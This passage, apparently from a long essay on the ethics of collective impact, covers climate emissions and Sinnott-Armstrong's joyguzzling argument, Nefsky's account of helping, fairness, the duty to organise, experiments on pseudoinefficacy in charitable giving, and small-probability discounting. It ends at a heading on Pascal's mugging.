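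The sum assumes that the effects of single drops add up. Anyone who thinks each of the thousand does nothing at all, even though together they do something, will reject this assumption. But they are then defending No Small Improvement, and still have to answer the staircase argument.

Spiekermann offers such a person a different reason to act. Suppose the torturers' victim always feels it when two more people press their buttons, but never when only one does. Each press then belongs to pairs that together cause pain he can feel. Spiekermann proposes that a press can add to the expected harm even if no single press hurts. It does so if it belongs to a smallest set of presses that together cause pain the victim can feel, and there is some chance that everyone else involved in the set will press and some chance that none of them will. He calls this a sketch, and it leaves open how much of a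 set's effect to assign to each act. Anyone weighing a pint against some other use of it would need to know that.

Neither answer helps if everyone else's contribution is already fixed. If 999 torturers have pressed their buttons and cannot undo it, Spiekermann thinks the last one is allowed to press his too, while Parfit was inclined to say he is not. Ana would be in the same position if she knew that exactly 9,999 pints were already in the cart. She would have no range of possible totals to average over, and it might be neither true nor false that the last drop helps anyone. She should probably still pour if the water is no use to her, because keeping it definitely helps nobody. But if a thirsty man were sitting beside the cart, she should give him the pint.

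## One Sunday drive: reasons to act that do not depend on making a difference

On a fine Sunday afternoon, Ana goes for a drive in a large sport utility vehicle, just because she enjoys it. The example comes from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whose 2005 chapter *It's Not My Fault* argues that a driver like Ana violates no moral obligation. He accepts that climate change is dangerous and that people are causing it, but he denies that her drive causes any of the harm.

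His argument about harm runs roughly as follows:

1. People have an obligation not to cause harm to others.
2. Ana's drive isn't necessary for climate change, which will happen whether or not she goes. It isn't sufficient either, because greenhouse gases do no damage unless a great many other people emit them too.
3. An act that is neither necessary nor sufficient for a harm causes it only if the act is unusual or the person intends the harm.
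4. Driving for fun is common, and Ana doesn't intend to hurt anyone.
5. So her drive causes no climate harm, and the obligation in step 1 doesn't forbid it.

Step 3 deals with an awkward case in which five people are pushing a car over a cliff with someone trapped inside, three would be enough, and a sixth joins in. Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that the sixth person harms the passenger, but only because pushing is unusual and the pusher intends the result. He also distinguishes global warming from climate change. The harm to people comes from storms and floods, and nobody could trace one to Ana's exhaust, even if it warmed the planet by an infinitesimal amount. He compares her to someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is already flooding.

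Step 3 is hard to defend. Vance (2025), in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, changes the cliff case so that everybody pushes just for light exercise, knowing that the passenger will die. A jogger who joins them for the same reason still seems to act wrongly. The fact that an act is common is not much of an excuse either. Lecture notes on the chapter, *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (=SA)*, point out that owning slaves was once common, but add that Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that a slave owner's conduct was sufficient by itself for the harm.

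Vance nevertheless agrees that one drive probably makes no difference. He calculates that burning a gallon of fuel adds proportionally as much to the atmosphere as a drop of water would add to a flood one metre deep and more than 40 times the area of Vatican City. This comparison shows only that the drive's share is tiny, and a tiny share of an enormous harm could still be worth avoiding. Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion requires a reason to think that a small amount of greenhouse gas does no harm.

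### Climate harm as an emergent property

In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) think that only large quantities of greenhouse gas increase the danger of climate change. They treat dangerous climate change as an emergent property, meaning one that a large collection has and its separate parts lack. Sliminess is another example, since a single molecule of oil isn't even slightly slimy. They also compare a single drive to plucking one hair, which makes no difference to whether a person is bald.

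The blog post *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) replies that this confuses a molecule by itself with a molecule added to many others. One water molecule can't be ice, but it takes at least 275 to form ice's crystal structure, so the 275th can make the difference. Similarly, the claim about carbon dioxide is that ten more kilograms may add to the danger when there are already trillions of tonnes in the atmosphere, not that ten kilograms would be dangerous in an otherwise clean one.

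The post also answers Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's example about engine oil. They find it implausible that each added molecule reduces the chance of a breakdown by 1 in 10²⁵. But as with the million purchases of chicken, if some molecules reduce the chance by less than that, others must reduce it by more.

The physics also counts against the emergence argument. A molecule of carbon dioxide absorbs and re-emits heat radiation whether or not there are others nearby, so warming doesn't appear only in bulk. Harm might still appear only in bulk, further along the chain from warming to weather to people. But the comparison with baldness is weak there too, because "bald" is vague, whereas a river either flows over a flood wall or doesn't. Even when suffering worsens by imperceptible steps, the arguments about the pint of water make it difficult to hold that no single step ever matters.

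### What ten kilograms of carbon dioxide can be expected to do

In 2011 the philosopher John Nolt estimated that the average American's lifetime greenhouse gas emissions seriously harm one or two people. He multiplied the American's share of the world's emissions by the total harm expected from climate change. Avram Hiller used Nolt's figure to calculate that each kilogram emitted causes an expected 0.43 hours of serious harm. A 25-mile drive that emits 14.1 kg therefore causes about six hours of expected serious harm, which Hiller describes as the moral equivalent of ruining somebody's afternoon.

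Nolt's figure is an average effect, and Ana needs the marginal effect of one more drive. Daniel Bressler's *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021) comes closer, because it estimates how many more people will die if the world emits one extra tonne. His central estimate is one excess death by the end of the century for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, counting only deaths related to temperature. If Ana's drive emits 10 kg, or 0.01 tonnes, then

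expected deaths = 0.01 ÷ 4,434 ≈ 0.0000023.

This is a little over two millionths of a death, or one death for every 443,400 such drives. If each death takes away 30 years of life, the drive causes an expected loss of 36 minutes of somebody's life. That seems a lot for an afternoon's entertainment, though some drives could still be worth it. The estimate is very uncertain. Bressler's range runs from a small reduction in deaths to three times his central figure, and his count includes deaths from heat and cold but not from floods, hunger or war.

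The calculation can't by itself refute Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, because Bressler's model has deaths rising smoothly with temperature and so assumes that small emissions have some effect. It does show how many deaths they would cause if that assumption is right.

Expected harms add up, so a long trip has the same total expected harm whether it is planned as one drive or as several. Hiller argues in *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality* that if two millionths of a death were too little to worry about, but the harm from a really long journey were not, a driver could cross the whole United States with a clear conscience by planning the trip as a series of short drives between neighbouring towns.

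### Would somebody else have crossed the threshold anyway?

Budolfson has a different objection, which Nefsky and Vance both report. Suppose Ana's exhaust does push the atmosphere past a dangerous tipping point. If she had stayed at home, other people's emissions would have pushed it past the same point almost immediately. The world emits 36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or another 10 kg about every nine millionths of a second, so at worst Ana brings a catastrophe forward by that much.

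The philosopher John Broome replies that even so short a time can matter because the atmosphere is chaotic, so a minute disturbance now can change where a storm strikes months later, or how severe it is. But Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, objects that the disturbance is just as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one, so the expected effect is nil. She prefers the reply that global emissions may one day peak and decline, and if the peak happens to coincide with a threshold, nobody else will cross it a moment later instead. She thinks this is very unlikely but possible, so each drive has a tiny chance of making things worse.

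A perhaps stronger reply resembles the argument from a million chickens to one. If the world emitted nothing for a year and then carried on as before, every threshold would come a year later. At Bressler's rate this would spare roughly eight million lives, though the rate describes small changes, so applying it to a whole year is only a rough guide. A year's emissions equal those of 3.6 trillion drives like Ana's, so skipping one drive delays the thresholds by about nine millionths of a second. If such a delay never had any expected benefit, it would be hard to see how 3.6 trillion of them could save millions of people. Chaos makes it impossible to tell which drives do the damage, and many must do some good by accident, but the average effect can't be zero if the year's total isn't.

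Nefsky has a further worry about relying on expected harm, even if the calculations are correct. She imagines Ms. Lavish, who heats an indoor swimming pool and takes her SUV out on most Sundays, and Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny flat and occasionally drives an old Toyota to the woods to hike. If one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's emit the same amount and give the same pleasure, they have the same expected value. So if Lavish's drive is wrong because of its expected harm, Green's is too, which Nefsky finds implausibly strict. She argues for an "imperfect" view, on which a person can have a duty to limit emissions without every avoidable drive being wrong.

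Someone who relies on expected harm can accept that the two drives are equally bad. Lavish does far more harm than Green because she does such things constantly, and people judging her are probably thinking of her whole way of life. Still, if an afternoon's fun doesn't justify 36 minutes of expected harm, Green should often stay at home too, and Nefsky is right that most people would not say so.

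### Helping without making a difference

But suppose Budolfson is right and Ana's drive makes no difference. Nefsky thinks Ana could still have a reason to stay at home. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that an act can make progress towards an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. In a 2016 post on the blog *Featured Philosop-her*, she observes that voters sometimes think of their vote this way. When told that it won't decide the election, they tend to appeal to duty or self-expression instead, but Nefsky thinks their original view was right.

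Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out her conditions. An act of some kind, X, can help to bring about an outcome, Y, if and only if both of these hold when the person acts:

1. It is possible that Y will fail to occur at least in part because there are too few acts of X.
2. It is possible that Y will occur at least in part because there are enough acts of X.

Nefsky lists only the first as a condition and leaves the second implicit. When both hold, the act is not superfluous, and this gives the person a reason to do it. If Y never occurs, or the act plays no part in causing it, the act hasn't helped, but the person still had a reason to do it.

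The food bank needs six volunteers, and on Friday nobody, including Ana, knows whether enough people will come. Both conditions hold, so she has a reason to go. If eight people turn up, including Ana, she has helped the food bank to open, although it would have opened without her. If nine others were certain to come, or only one other could, the outcome would already be settled and her going could not help.

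An act can also be part of a cause without helping. In Asker's example, people on a leaking ship bail out water with buckets, unaware that infallible pumps will start just in time if the bailing fails. Their bailing may keep the ship afloat, but they haven't helped to save it, because it was never going to sink.

In Ana's case, the act is leaving the car at home and the outcome is a significant reduction in climate harm. The severity of climate change is still undecided and depends partly on how much people drive, so on Nefsky's account Ana has a reason not to take the drive.

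Asker's objection is that this account fails the tests Nefsky applies to her rivals. There are three:

- *Weightiness.* The reason must be strong enough that a little extra pleasure or convenience doesn't easily outweigh it.
- *Generalizability.* It must apply across the whole range of cases that concern us, including votes, purchases, emissions and typical gifts to relieve poverty.
- *Connectedness.* It must not be a reason that has lost touch with the problem, as Nefsky says some appeals to participation have.

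Nefsky thinks expected value fails the first two conditions. It may give no reason to act in cases without thresholds, and only a very weak one where the chance or the effect is tiny. Asker argues that helping can't meet the first two conditions together and also fails the third.

Making the ship's pumps slightly less reliable shows why the weight of a passenger's reason to scoop is a problem. If the pumps never fail, scooping is superfluous. If they fail once in a million times, both of Nefsky's conditions hold and every passenger has a reason to scoop. It would be strange for so small a change to give passengers a serious reason when they had none before. But if the reason's strength depends on how likely the scooping is to matter, it may sometimes be as weak as the reasons Nefsky finds unsatisfactory.

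She could answer that the relevant chance is usually much larger than the chance of being pivotal. In a close election, the number of votes is practically certain to settle the result, even though any one vote has perhaps a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing so. She would still have to say how much of the result should count in favour of each vote. If all of it counts for every voter, nearly everyone has an overwhelming reason to vote. If each voter gets only a share of it, the account begins to look like the share-of-the-total view, which led Ruth to choose the wrong rescue.

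*What Is the Point of Helping?* objects that Nefsky's account has unacceptable results in certain cases, so there may never be a reason to help in her sense. It concludes that even if there is sometimes a reason to act without making a difference, she has not found the right one.

In her 2023 paper, Nefsky allows that participation, fairness and expressing one's values can all matter. But she again argues that they can't be the main part of the answer, and that any good answer must first show how an individual act could be useful. If she is right, a flaw in her account of helping is a reason to find a better account of usefulness, and the alternatives that leave usefulness out have a more serious problem.

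### Participation in what a group does

The best-known of these alternatives is Christopher Kutz's account in *Complicity* (2000). According to Kutz, people act together when each intends to do their part in a joint project. A child who fills a bucket to wet the sand for the group's sandcastle is taking part, but one who fills it to pour over someone's head is not. Everyone who takes part can say "we did it" and is to some extent accountable for the results, whether or not their own contribution made a difference.

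This account fits drivers poorly, since they have no joint project that damages the climate. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* suggests a way round this. Ana could take part in a project of protecting the climate by driving less, and the account might imply that she has reason to join it.

A second difficulty is that someone can be accountable without having done wrong. In an example of Kutz's, two friends go on a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. The friend who fetched the drinks may owe the gardener an apology, but she did nothing wrong. A torturer whose switch made no difference might say the same of himself. Kutz could answer that the torturer, unlike the picnicker, can foresee the harm. Nefsky is not sure this is enough, since the torturer can also foresee that his joining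 in won't affect the harm.

Nefsky's main objection is a dilemma. Suppose Ana asks why she should pour her pint of water into the cart, and someone tells her that she would be doing her part to relieve the travellers' thirst. If the pint is useless, it is unclear why pouring it counts as doing her part. The answer seems to assume that the pint helps, which is what Ana was asking. Nefsky calls this the superfluity problem. If pouring counts because it expresses solidarity, Ana could hold up a supportive banner instead and keep the water. The disconnect problem is that the reason then no longer favours the one thing that would relieve the thirst if enough people did it.

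Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren try to avoid both problems by dropping the requirement of an intention. On their view, Ana participates if she adds to the physical quantity that produces the effect, such as the water in the cart or the carbon dioxide in the air, provided that enough others add to it too. They even count groups that are merely possible. Nefsky replies that this would give Ana a reason not to walk down her quiet street, because people would be crushed if the whole city walked down it at once.

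That part is easy to repair by leaving out groups that will certainly never form. A harder case for them involves two starving hikers and a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. The machine already holds ten dollars, so it will deliver two bars. A passer-by who adds another dollar adds to the money that feeds the hikers, so she is a participant, but her dollar does nothing for them. Nefsky thinks such participation seems to matter only when people tacitly assume that the contribution is useful.

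Vance defends the more direct principle that it is wrong, other things being equal, to join a harmful group activity if the harm is severe, one intends or foresees it, and one can hold back without much sacrifice. By this principle, pleasure drives are wrong even if they cause no harm. Sinnott-Armstrong had already rejected a similar principle. In his example, everyone in a crowded airport is talking, and some people miss their flights because the noise drowns out the announcements. He remarks loudly that he wishes everyone would be quiet. He thinks he does nothing wrong, because the others would have drowned out the announcements anyway.

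In Vance's higher-stakes version, the noise stops a courier from hearing her name on the loudspeaker, she misses her flight, and the patient waiting for the kidney she is carrying dies. Staff have handed out leaflets warning that the noise is likely to cause harm. Adding to the noise now does seem wrong. But readers may find it hard to believe that one voice fewer could not possibly have helped the courier to hear. Nefsky warns that intuitions about whether an act is useful are unclear in cases like these, and this case doesn't clearly show that participation matters when the act is definitely useless.

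### Fairness

If a group ought to prevent some harm and most members are doing their part, it seems unfair for one member to leave the work to the others. Garrett Cullity has developed this idea, which works well for someone who sneaks onto the subway without paying, since they enjoy a service that exists only because other people buy tickets. But if Ana keeps her pint of water, she gains nothing from the other people's gifts, so any unfairness must come from her failure to share a burden.

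Fairness can distinguish Lavish from Green, which gives it a clear advantage over expected harm. If eight billion people equally shared the world's annual emissions of 36 billion tonnes, each could emit 4.5 tonnes a year. Green might take her hiking trips and stay well within that share, while Lavish would exceed it many times over.

But the appeal to fairness faces Nefsky's dilemma too. A fair share of the work has to be a share of something that helps. If everyone else were carrying water to a fire and Ana's bucket had no bottom, she would not be treating them unfairly by sitting down. Similarly, emissions are worth rationing because they do harm, and if no single person's emissions do any, it is unclear why Lavish's neighbours should mind that she exceeds her ration. Fairness is also a weaker reason when few others are doing their part, as is the case with driving for pleasure.

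### The duty to organise

Sinnott-Armstrong doesn't conclude that Ana may ignore climate change. If a bridge is unsafe, he says, the government ought to repair it, and a citizen is obliged to press the government to do so but not to fill one crack herself. He thinks it is better to enjoy a Sunday drive while working to make such drives illegal than to stay at home and do nothing else.

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, also thinks the main duty is to organise. She writes about harms that emerge from many people's uncoordinated acts, such as climate change, gentrification and unsafe lending. Individuals holding back separately can't reliably prevent these harms, because many people won't do it, and the burden falls unfairly on those who do. They should therefore try to create institutions that prevent the harm reliably, fairly and efficiently.

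Kahn takes the idea of a duty to collectivize from the philosopher Stephanie Collins. For Collins, the duty applies to people who could help by forming a group when no existing group can. Kahn applies it to the people whose acts contribute to the problem, who must organise to stop what they would otherwise go on causing. In the meantime, she argues, they have a second duty to avoid acts of the kind that cause serious harm if that harm is close and institutions will come too late, as long as restraint could still help to prevent it. This second duty relies on Nefsky's account of helping, so it has the same difficulties.

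In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks argues that people ought to contribute only if they have a good enough chance of helping to bring about the result. The more important the result, the smaller the chance they should accept. After an hour's fruitless search of a shopping mall, it is reasonable to stop looking for a lost teddy bear, but not for a lost child. When too few people are willing to contribute, the duty may instead be to persuade others to contribute.

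Political organising can seem to face the same problem as giving up a drive. Nefsky points out that a government's decision seems no more likely to depend on one signature or one protester than the climate does on one drive. The lecture notes raise this against Sinnott-Armstrong, since his defence of driving for fun may also excuse political inaction. Hindriks doubts that he can consistently reject a duty not to take the drive and keep a duty to act politically. Sinnott-Armstrong could answer that a law passes or fails at a definite threshold, so one person's action has a small chance of a large effect. But he would then have to explain why a drive has no such chance.

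For someone who counts small chances, spending an afternoon organising may be much better than giving up a drive. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ana's Sunday on a campaign has a 1 in 10 million chance of bringing about a law that cuts emissions by 100 million tonnes. The expected cut is ten tonnes, as much as she would save by giving up a thousand drives. If the chance were 1 in 100 billion, the expected cut would be one kilogram, and she would save more by giving up a single drive.

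Organising can also change what other people do, which staying home on a Sunday mostly doesn't. In the wholesaler example, each of the 1,500 people willing to give up chicken may be right that stopping alone is useless, but 1,000 chickens a week may depend on the organiser who gets them to stop together. The 900th person to join her campaign can't claim that effect and still has to ask whether one more member makes a difference.

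## The donor told of a second child: experiments on feeling ineffective

It is hard to establish whether one drive or one vote changes anything. In an experiment, psychologists can remove most of that doubt by telling a donor exactly whom a gift will help. They can then vary something else, such as how many other children the donor hears about, and see whether the donor is still as keen to give.

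Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) report seven experiments of this kind in *Pseudoinefficacy*. The title is their word for being put off helping some people by the thought of others one cannot help. Earlier research had found that people prefer to save a high proportion of those at risk, but in these experiments the donor cannot help the extra children at all. The researchers suspected that thinking about these children causes bad feelings, which spoil the "warm glow" people expect from doing good.

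### One child or two

In the first experiment, 94 Swedish students each received seven ten-kronor coins for filling in a survey, along with a letter from the charity Save the Children. For 43 of them, the letter described one starving child, either a girl called Rokia or a boy called Moussa. The other 51 read about both children and learned that their gift would go to one or the other. Students who read about one child gave 26.5 kronor on average, and those who read about two gave 20.2, or about a quarter less. They also felt less positive about giving. (Västfjäll and colleagues later call these donations hypothetical, although they describe real coins and an envelope to put them in.)

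A second experiment tested whether the students who read about both children gave less because they didn't know which child would get the money. It asked 104 students how they would feel about helping a girl called Nayani. One group saw only her. A second saw her in colour beside faded pictures of six children they could not help, and a third saw all seven in colour without learning which one a gift would help. On a scale from 0 to 7, average warm glow was 3.3 in the first group, 2.5 in the second and 2.9 in the third. The second group reported the least warm glow even though they knew they would be helping Nayani, so uncertainty about the recipient can't be the main explanation.

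The third experiment was the largest, with 543 Americans. Each rated one version first and then saw the others, so the results allow two comparisons.

| Children helped / out of reach | Warm glow (0–100), first version seen | Warm glow, all versions seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| 1 / 1 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| 1 / 6 | 47.1 | 45.4 |
| 2 / 0 | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| 2 / 1 | 60.4 | 51.4 |

The first column of ratings is weaker evidence than it looks. Västfjäll and colleagues mark both drops as significant, but the usual test needs a gap of about two standard errors. Answers varied so much between people that the drop from 54.9 to 50.8 is only about one standard error, a gap that chance often produces, and the drop to 47.1 is a little under two. When two children got help, adding a child who could not be helped seemed to raise warm glow, though not significantly. The last column is more convincing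 because it compares answers from the same person. Oddly, it also shows that people expected almost exactly as much warm glow from helping one child as from helping two.

A fourth pair of experiments, with 143 students in a classroom and 48 in a laboratory, had a similar result. Students rated how good they expected to feel about helping six children while a seventh was out of reach, then two, then one, and finally one child when no other child was presented. This warm glow fell as the number of children helped fell from six to one, but it was highest for the single child presented alone.

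### Shapes and sharks

The last two experiments tested whether bad feelings cause the drop. To check whether six extra pictures simply distract people from the child they can help, the researchers showed some of 148 students a child beside six unhelped children and showed the others the same child beside six plain shapes. Only the pictures of unhelped children reduced warm glow. The worse people felt about those children, the less warm glow they expected (a correlation of 0.32), while feelings about the shapes showed no such link.

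With another 104 students, the researchers replaced the shapes with unpleasant pictures unrelated to poverty, such as one of a shark. Warm glow fell about as much as it did with the unhelped children. People seem to average their feelings about everything in front of them, so a bad feeling from any source lowers the average. Västfjäll and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which each person saw only one of two dinner sets. People offered more for 24 intact pieces than for the same 24 plus eight more intact pieces and some broken ones.

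These results concern warm glow, however. Only the first experiment measured giving, and only that one asked whether a gift was likely to make a real difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 2.4 for one child and 2.1 for one of two children, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments therefore show that people felt less good about helping, with little evidence that they felt ineffective.

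### People who want to give more

*Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World*, an earlier manuscript by the same researchers (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2014), includes two more experiments, both about donations. In the first, 662 American students saw one child they could help and six they could not, and imagined having $25 to give. They then said whether the six had put them off helping or had made them feel bad and want to help more.

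| Reaction to the six children | Number of students | Warm glow | Gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put off | 203 | 60.0 | $9.45 |
| Neither | 269 | 66.0 | $10.81 |
| Motivated | 190 | 72.2 | $14.24 |

Almost as many students said the six children had motivated them as said the children had put them off. But everyone saw the six children, so the experiment can't show that seeing them changed what anyone gave. The students in the bottom row might be more generous people who would have offered more for the single child anyway.

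In the second experiment, which did have a comparison, half of the 353 American adults learned that other donors had already helped the six children, and the other half learned that nobody could help them. The people who said they were put off offered about $13 when nobody could help the six, and more than $20 when other donors had. But this group had only 51 people, who had sorted themselves into it by their answers. The average offer across all participants did not differ significantly between the two versions.

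It is unclear why people react so differently. In an earlier study by Mayorga, students who felt put off scored higher on neuroticism and found it harder to manage their negative emotions.

### Has anyone repeated the result?

In *An Introspection Intervention for Perceived Inefficacy in Charitable Giving*, Mayorga (2019) tried to reproduce the effect with many more people and failed. Mayorga showed 605 Americans a short Save the Children video about Nusair, a starving baby in Yemen. Half of them also saw a picture of other children and read that aid often cannot reach those children. Everyone had a chance of winning $100 and said how much of it they would give away.

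Warm glow averaged 58.5 without the other children and 61.7 with them, and the average gift was $45 without them and $50 with them. Neither difference was significant, and both were in the opposite direction to what Mayorga expected. A rough calculation from his figures suggests that the picture could have reduced the average gift by at most a little over a dollar, or about 3%, whereas the second child reduced gifts by about a quarter in the Swedish experiment. People who saw the other children also didn't think their gift would help any less. Their average rating was 4.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for those who saw only the video.

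Mayorga's second study was about giving blood. Its 384 participants read about a child who depends on transfusions, and half also saw facts about how much blood patients need and a picture of somebody giving blood. Again, the extra material had no significant effect on warm glow or intention to donate.

The first study may have failed because the video was so upsetting that the picture could add little, and participants did find the picture less upsetting. But this doesn't explain the blood study, which began with a picture of a happy girl. Mayorga also wonders whether the effect appears only with named children or only among certain people, such as young students. The children out of reach in Yemen had no names, and the blood study had no particular child out of reach, so neither study repeats the Swedish experiment exactly.

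Some of the research behind the idea is also in doubt. Västfjäll and colleagues started partly from a 2007 study by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, in which people gave much less to a starving girl after learning that she was one of millions. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one failed attempt to repeat that study. The attempt tested whether people favor identified victims over statistical ones, so it bears only indirectly on pseudoinefficacy. Mayorga also cites a large meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues, which found that people feel less concern, and expect less impact and less warm glow, as the number of victims grows, though the effects were fairly small.

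Some people say that thinking about others they can't help puts them off giving, but there is little evidence that it makes donors as a whole give less.

### Is it a mistake to give less?

Giving Nayani less because of the six other children is hard to justify by the gift's impact, since a hundred kronor buys her the same food whether or not the donor has seen the others. Västfjäll and colleagues illustrate this by adding a second child to Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. As you are about to wade in, you see the second child going under, too far away to reach. Hardly anyone would think this a reason to walk away from the first child.

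A rescuer who saves one child and watches another drown will naturally feel worse than a rescuer who saw only the child they saved. Feeling less warm glow is not a mistake, but treating that feeling as a measure of how much good the rescue did would be. People in the third experiment expected no more warm glow from saving two children than from saving one, so it is a poor measure anyway.

The best defence of the donors is that hearing about more children gives them evidence about whether the gift will work. If a charity says it can't reach six children out of seven, a donor may reasonably wonder whether it is well run and whether the food will reach the seventh. If the donor used to think that 80% of such gifts get through and now thinks 60% do, each krona does a quarter less good in expectation, and it would make sense to give less or choose another charity.

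The experiments don't fully exclude this. The Swedish students who read about two children gave slightly lower answers about making a difference, although the gap may be due to chance. The donors who were put off by the six children, but offered more when others had helped those six, might have taken that help as evidence that aid was working. But the defence doesn't explain why a picture of a shark, which contains no information about how well a charity delivers food, reduced warm glow about as much as the unhelped children did. In the third experiment, the instructions also described the organisation as trusted. In a better test, researchers would tell donors exactly why the other children were out of reach, guarantee delivery to the one child, and measure both what donors gave and how much good they thought it would do.

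The donor might also infer that the need is endless. This would matter if it meant Nayani would be starving again next month whatever anyone gave. If it means only that there will always be other hungry children, the gift still helps her just as much.

Or perhaps the donor wants to solve the problem and not just reduce it. This is sensible when most of the benefit comes from solving it completely. A disease may spread again after most of a country has been vaccinated, for example, but once it is eradicated nobody needs the vaccine. Feeding a hungry child, however, helps that child even if others go without. The 2014 manuscript gives a political example, in which an American official defended inaction in the Syrian war by saying "We can't fix Syria." Västfjäll and colleagues accept that intervening might have been expensive and dangerous, but they argue that being unable to fix the country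 was no reason to abandon the millions of people whom intervention could have protected.

Even donors who care only about complete solutions have trouble explaining the pattern in the experiments. Everyone who reads about Rokia already knows that other children are hungry. Feeding her doesn't end world hunger in either version of the letter, so a donor with that aim should be equally unmoved by both. To justify giving less in only one version, the donor would have to care about solving the problem as the letter presents it, and it is hard to see why the choice of photographs should matter so much. The same point weakens the inference about endless need, since readers learn little from hearing about a second hungry child.

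By this standard, the people who felt motivated by the six children are no more rational than those who felt put off. If the gift does the same good in both versions, a donor has no more reason to raise it than to lower it. The motivated donors may do more good, but if they gave more only to feel better, the size of their gifts also depended on the photographs.

It isn't clear how to correct the mistake. Västfjäll and colleagues suggest that charities leave out the larger numbers, such as the "3 million in need" that one charity printed above a picture of a starving child, or remind donors where the bad feeling comes from. Mayorga tried something like the second idea by asking people to rate how much each consideration, including the children who could not receive aid, should influence them. In the study about Yemen, this did not raise warm glow or gifts overall.

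### Feeling smaller in a larger group

People can also feel ineffective when others might help. *Illusions of efficacy* (Kerr, 1989) reports four experiments on social dilemmas, in which each member of a group does better by keeping their contribution, but everyone does worse if too few contribute.

When the group got its reward only if enough members contributed, people thought their own contribution mattered less in larger groups. They were right, because each member of a larger group was less likely to decide the outcome, just as each voter is in a larger electorate.

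Kerr designed the second and third experiments so that a member's contribution improved the group's chances by the same amount whatever the group's size. In a hypothetical case where each contribution adds one percentage point to the group's chance of winning a prize, Ana adds one point whether she has four companions or forty. Kerr's participants still felt more effective when the group was smaller.

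The last experiment measured how people judged the power of the whole group. When a third of the members had to contribute, people generally thought smaller groups were more likely to succeed, even in conditions where larger groups were. Whether a smaller or larger group is more likely to succeed depends on how willing people are to contribute. If each person has a 20% chance of contributing, a group of three has a 49% chance of getting the one contribution it needs, while a group of thirty has a 6% chance of getting its ten. If each person has a 50% chance, the figures are 88% for the small group and 98% for the large one.

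Kerr thinks people learn from the groups they have belonged to that one person matters less in a crowd, and then apply this rule of thumb too widely. The error would be understandable, because the rule is often right. But it is a bad guide for somebody giving to a charity with a million supporters. If her $50 pays for a child's school books, it would buy the same books if the charity had only ten supporters.

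Feeling ineffective can also be an excuse. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1997), in *and besides, I probably couldn't have made a difference anyway*, found that when cooperating required a bigger sacrifice, people not only cooperated less but also thought that cooperating would do the group less good. A second experiment ruled out one alternative explanation. The finding suggests that a commuter might think taking the bus is more pointless on a wet morning, although it saves as much carbon as on a sunny one. The experiments give people a reason to check their estimate of how much good they can do when it excuses them from something unpleasant, but they don't show that the estimate is wrong.

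Surveys about artificial intelligence record a similar sense of powerlessness, but they can't show whether it is mistaken. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults. Asked how much control they have over whether AI is used in their lives, 13% said a great deal or quite a bit, 30% said some, and 57% said not too much or none. In a later Pew survey of 3,488 adults, described in Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say*, 53% said they had not too much or no control over the use of AI in their healthcare, and 63% wanted more say. The Next Web (2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, which reflects trust in institutions rather than personal power. None of these questions covers whether a person could affect how AI develops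 by voting, campaigning or working on it. A person might have no control over the software their hospital uses but still have a small chance of changing the law on it.

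## A one-in-a-million part in stopping an asteroid: may very small chances be ignored?

Unlike a gift that feeds a hungry child, which is certain to do some good, an effort to prevent a disaster may have only a tiny chance of doing any. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that is going to hit the Earth and kill all eight billion people. It could be on any of a million equally likely paths. Ana is one of a million people who each own a small interceptor and can send it along one path for $100.

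Ana's launch has a one in a million chance of stopping the asteroid, so it saves 8 billion ÷ 1 million = 8,000 lives in expectation. If everyone launches, each along a different path, one interceptor is sure to stop it. But suppose they all treat any chance below one in a hundred thousand as zero. Ana then sees a $100 cost and no benefit, so she doesn't launch, nobody else does either, and the asteroid hits.

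Their rule is small-probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some cut-off as zero. The philosopher Petra Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, argues against it with a similar case. In her case, an asteroid will almost certainly hit unless a defence system stops it. Each system has only a tiny chance of doing so, but if enough of them try, one will probably succeed. She distinguishes three possibilities for a single operator.

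| | Asteroid hits whatever the operator does | The operator's attempt decides | Asteroid misses whatever the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Collision, and the cost | No collision, and the cost | No collision, and the cost |
| Do nothing | Collision | Collision | No collision |

An operator who ignores the middle column as too unlikely will do nothing, because that saves the cost in both of the others.

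In Kosonen's case, the systems could all miss. If a million systems each have an independent one in a million chance of hitting the asteroid, the chance that at least one hits is about 63%, and it takes 4.6 million systems to reach 99%. Each additional system adds less when there are many others, because it matters only if they all miss. With 999,999 others, one more raises the chance of a hit by 0.37 in a million, which still saves about 2,900 lives on average.

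The two shooters faced an each/we dilemma because neither could save the victim by holding back alone. Ana does not face one, because her launch is well worth $100 whatever the others do. Anyone who multiplies the chance by the lives at stake will launch, so the group fails only because its members ignore chances below the cut-off.

### Pascal's mugging

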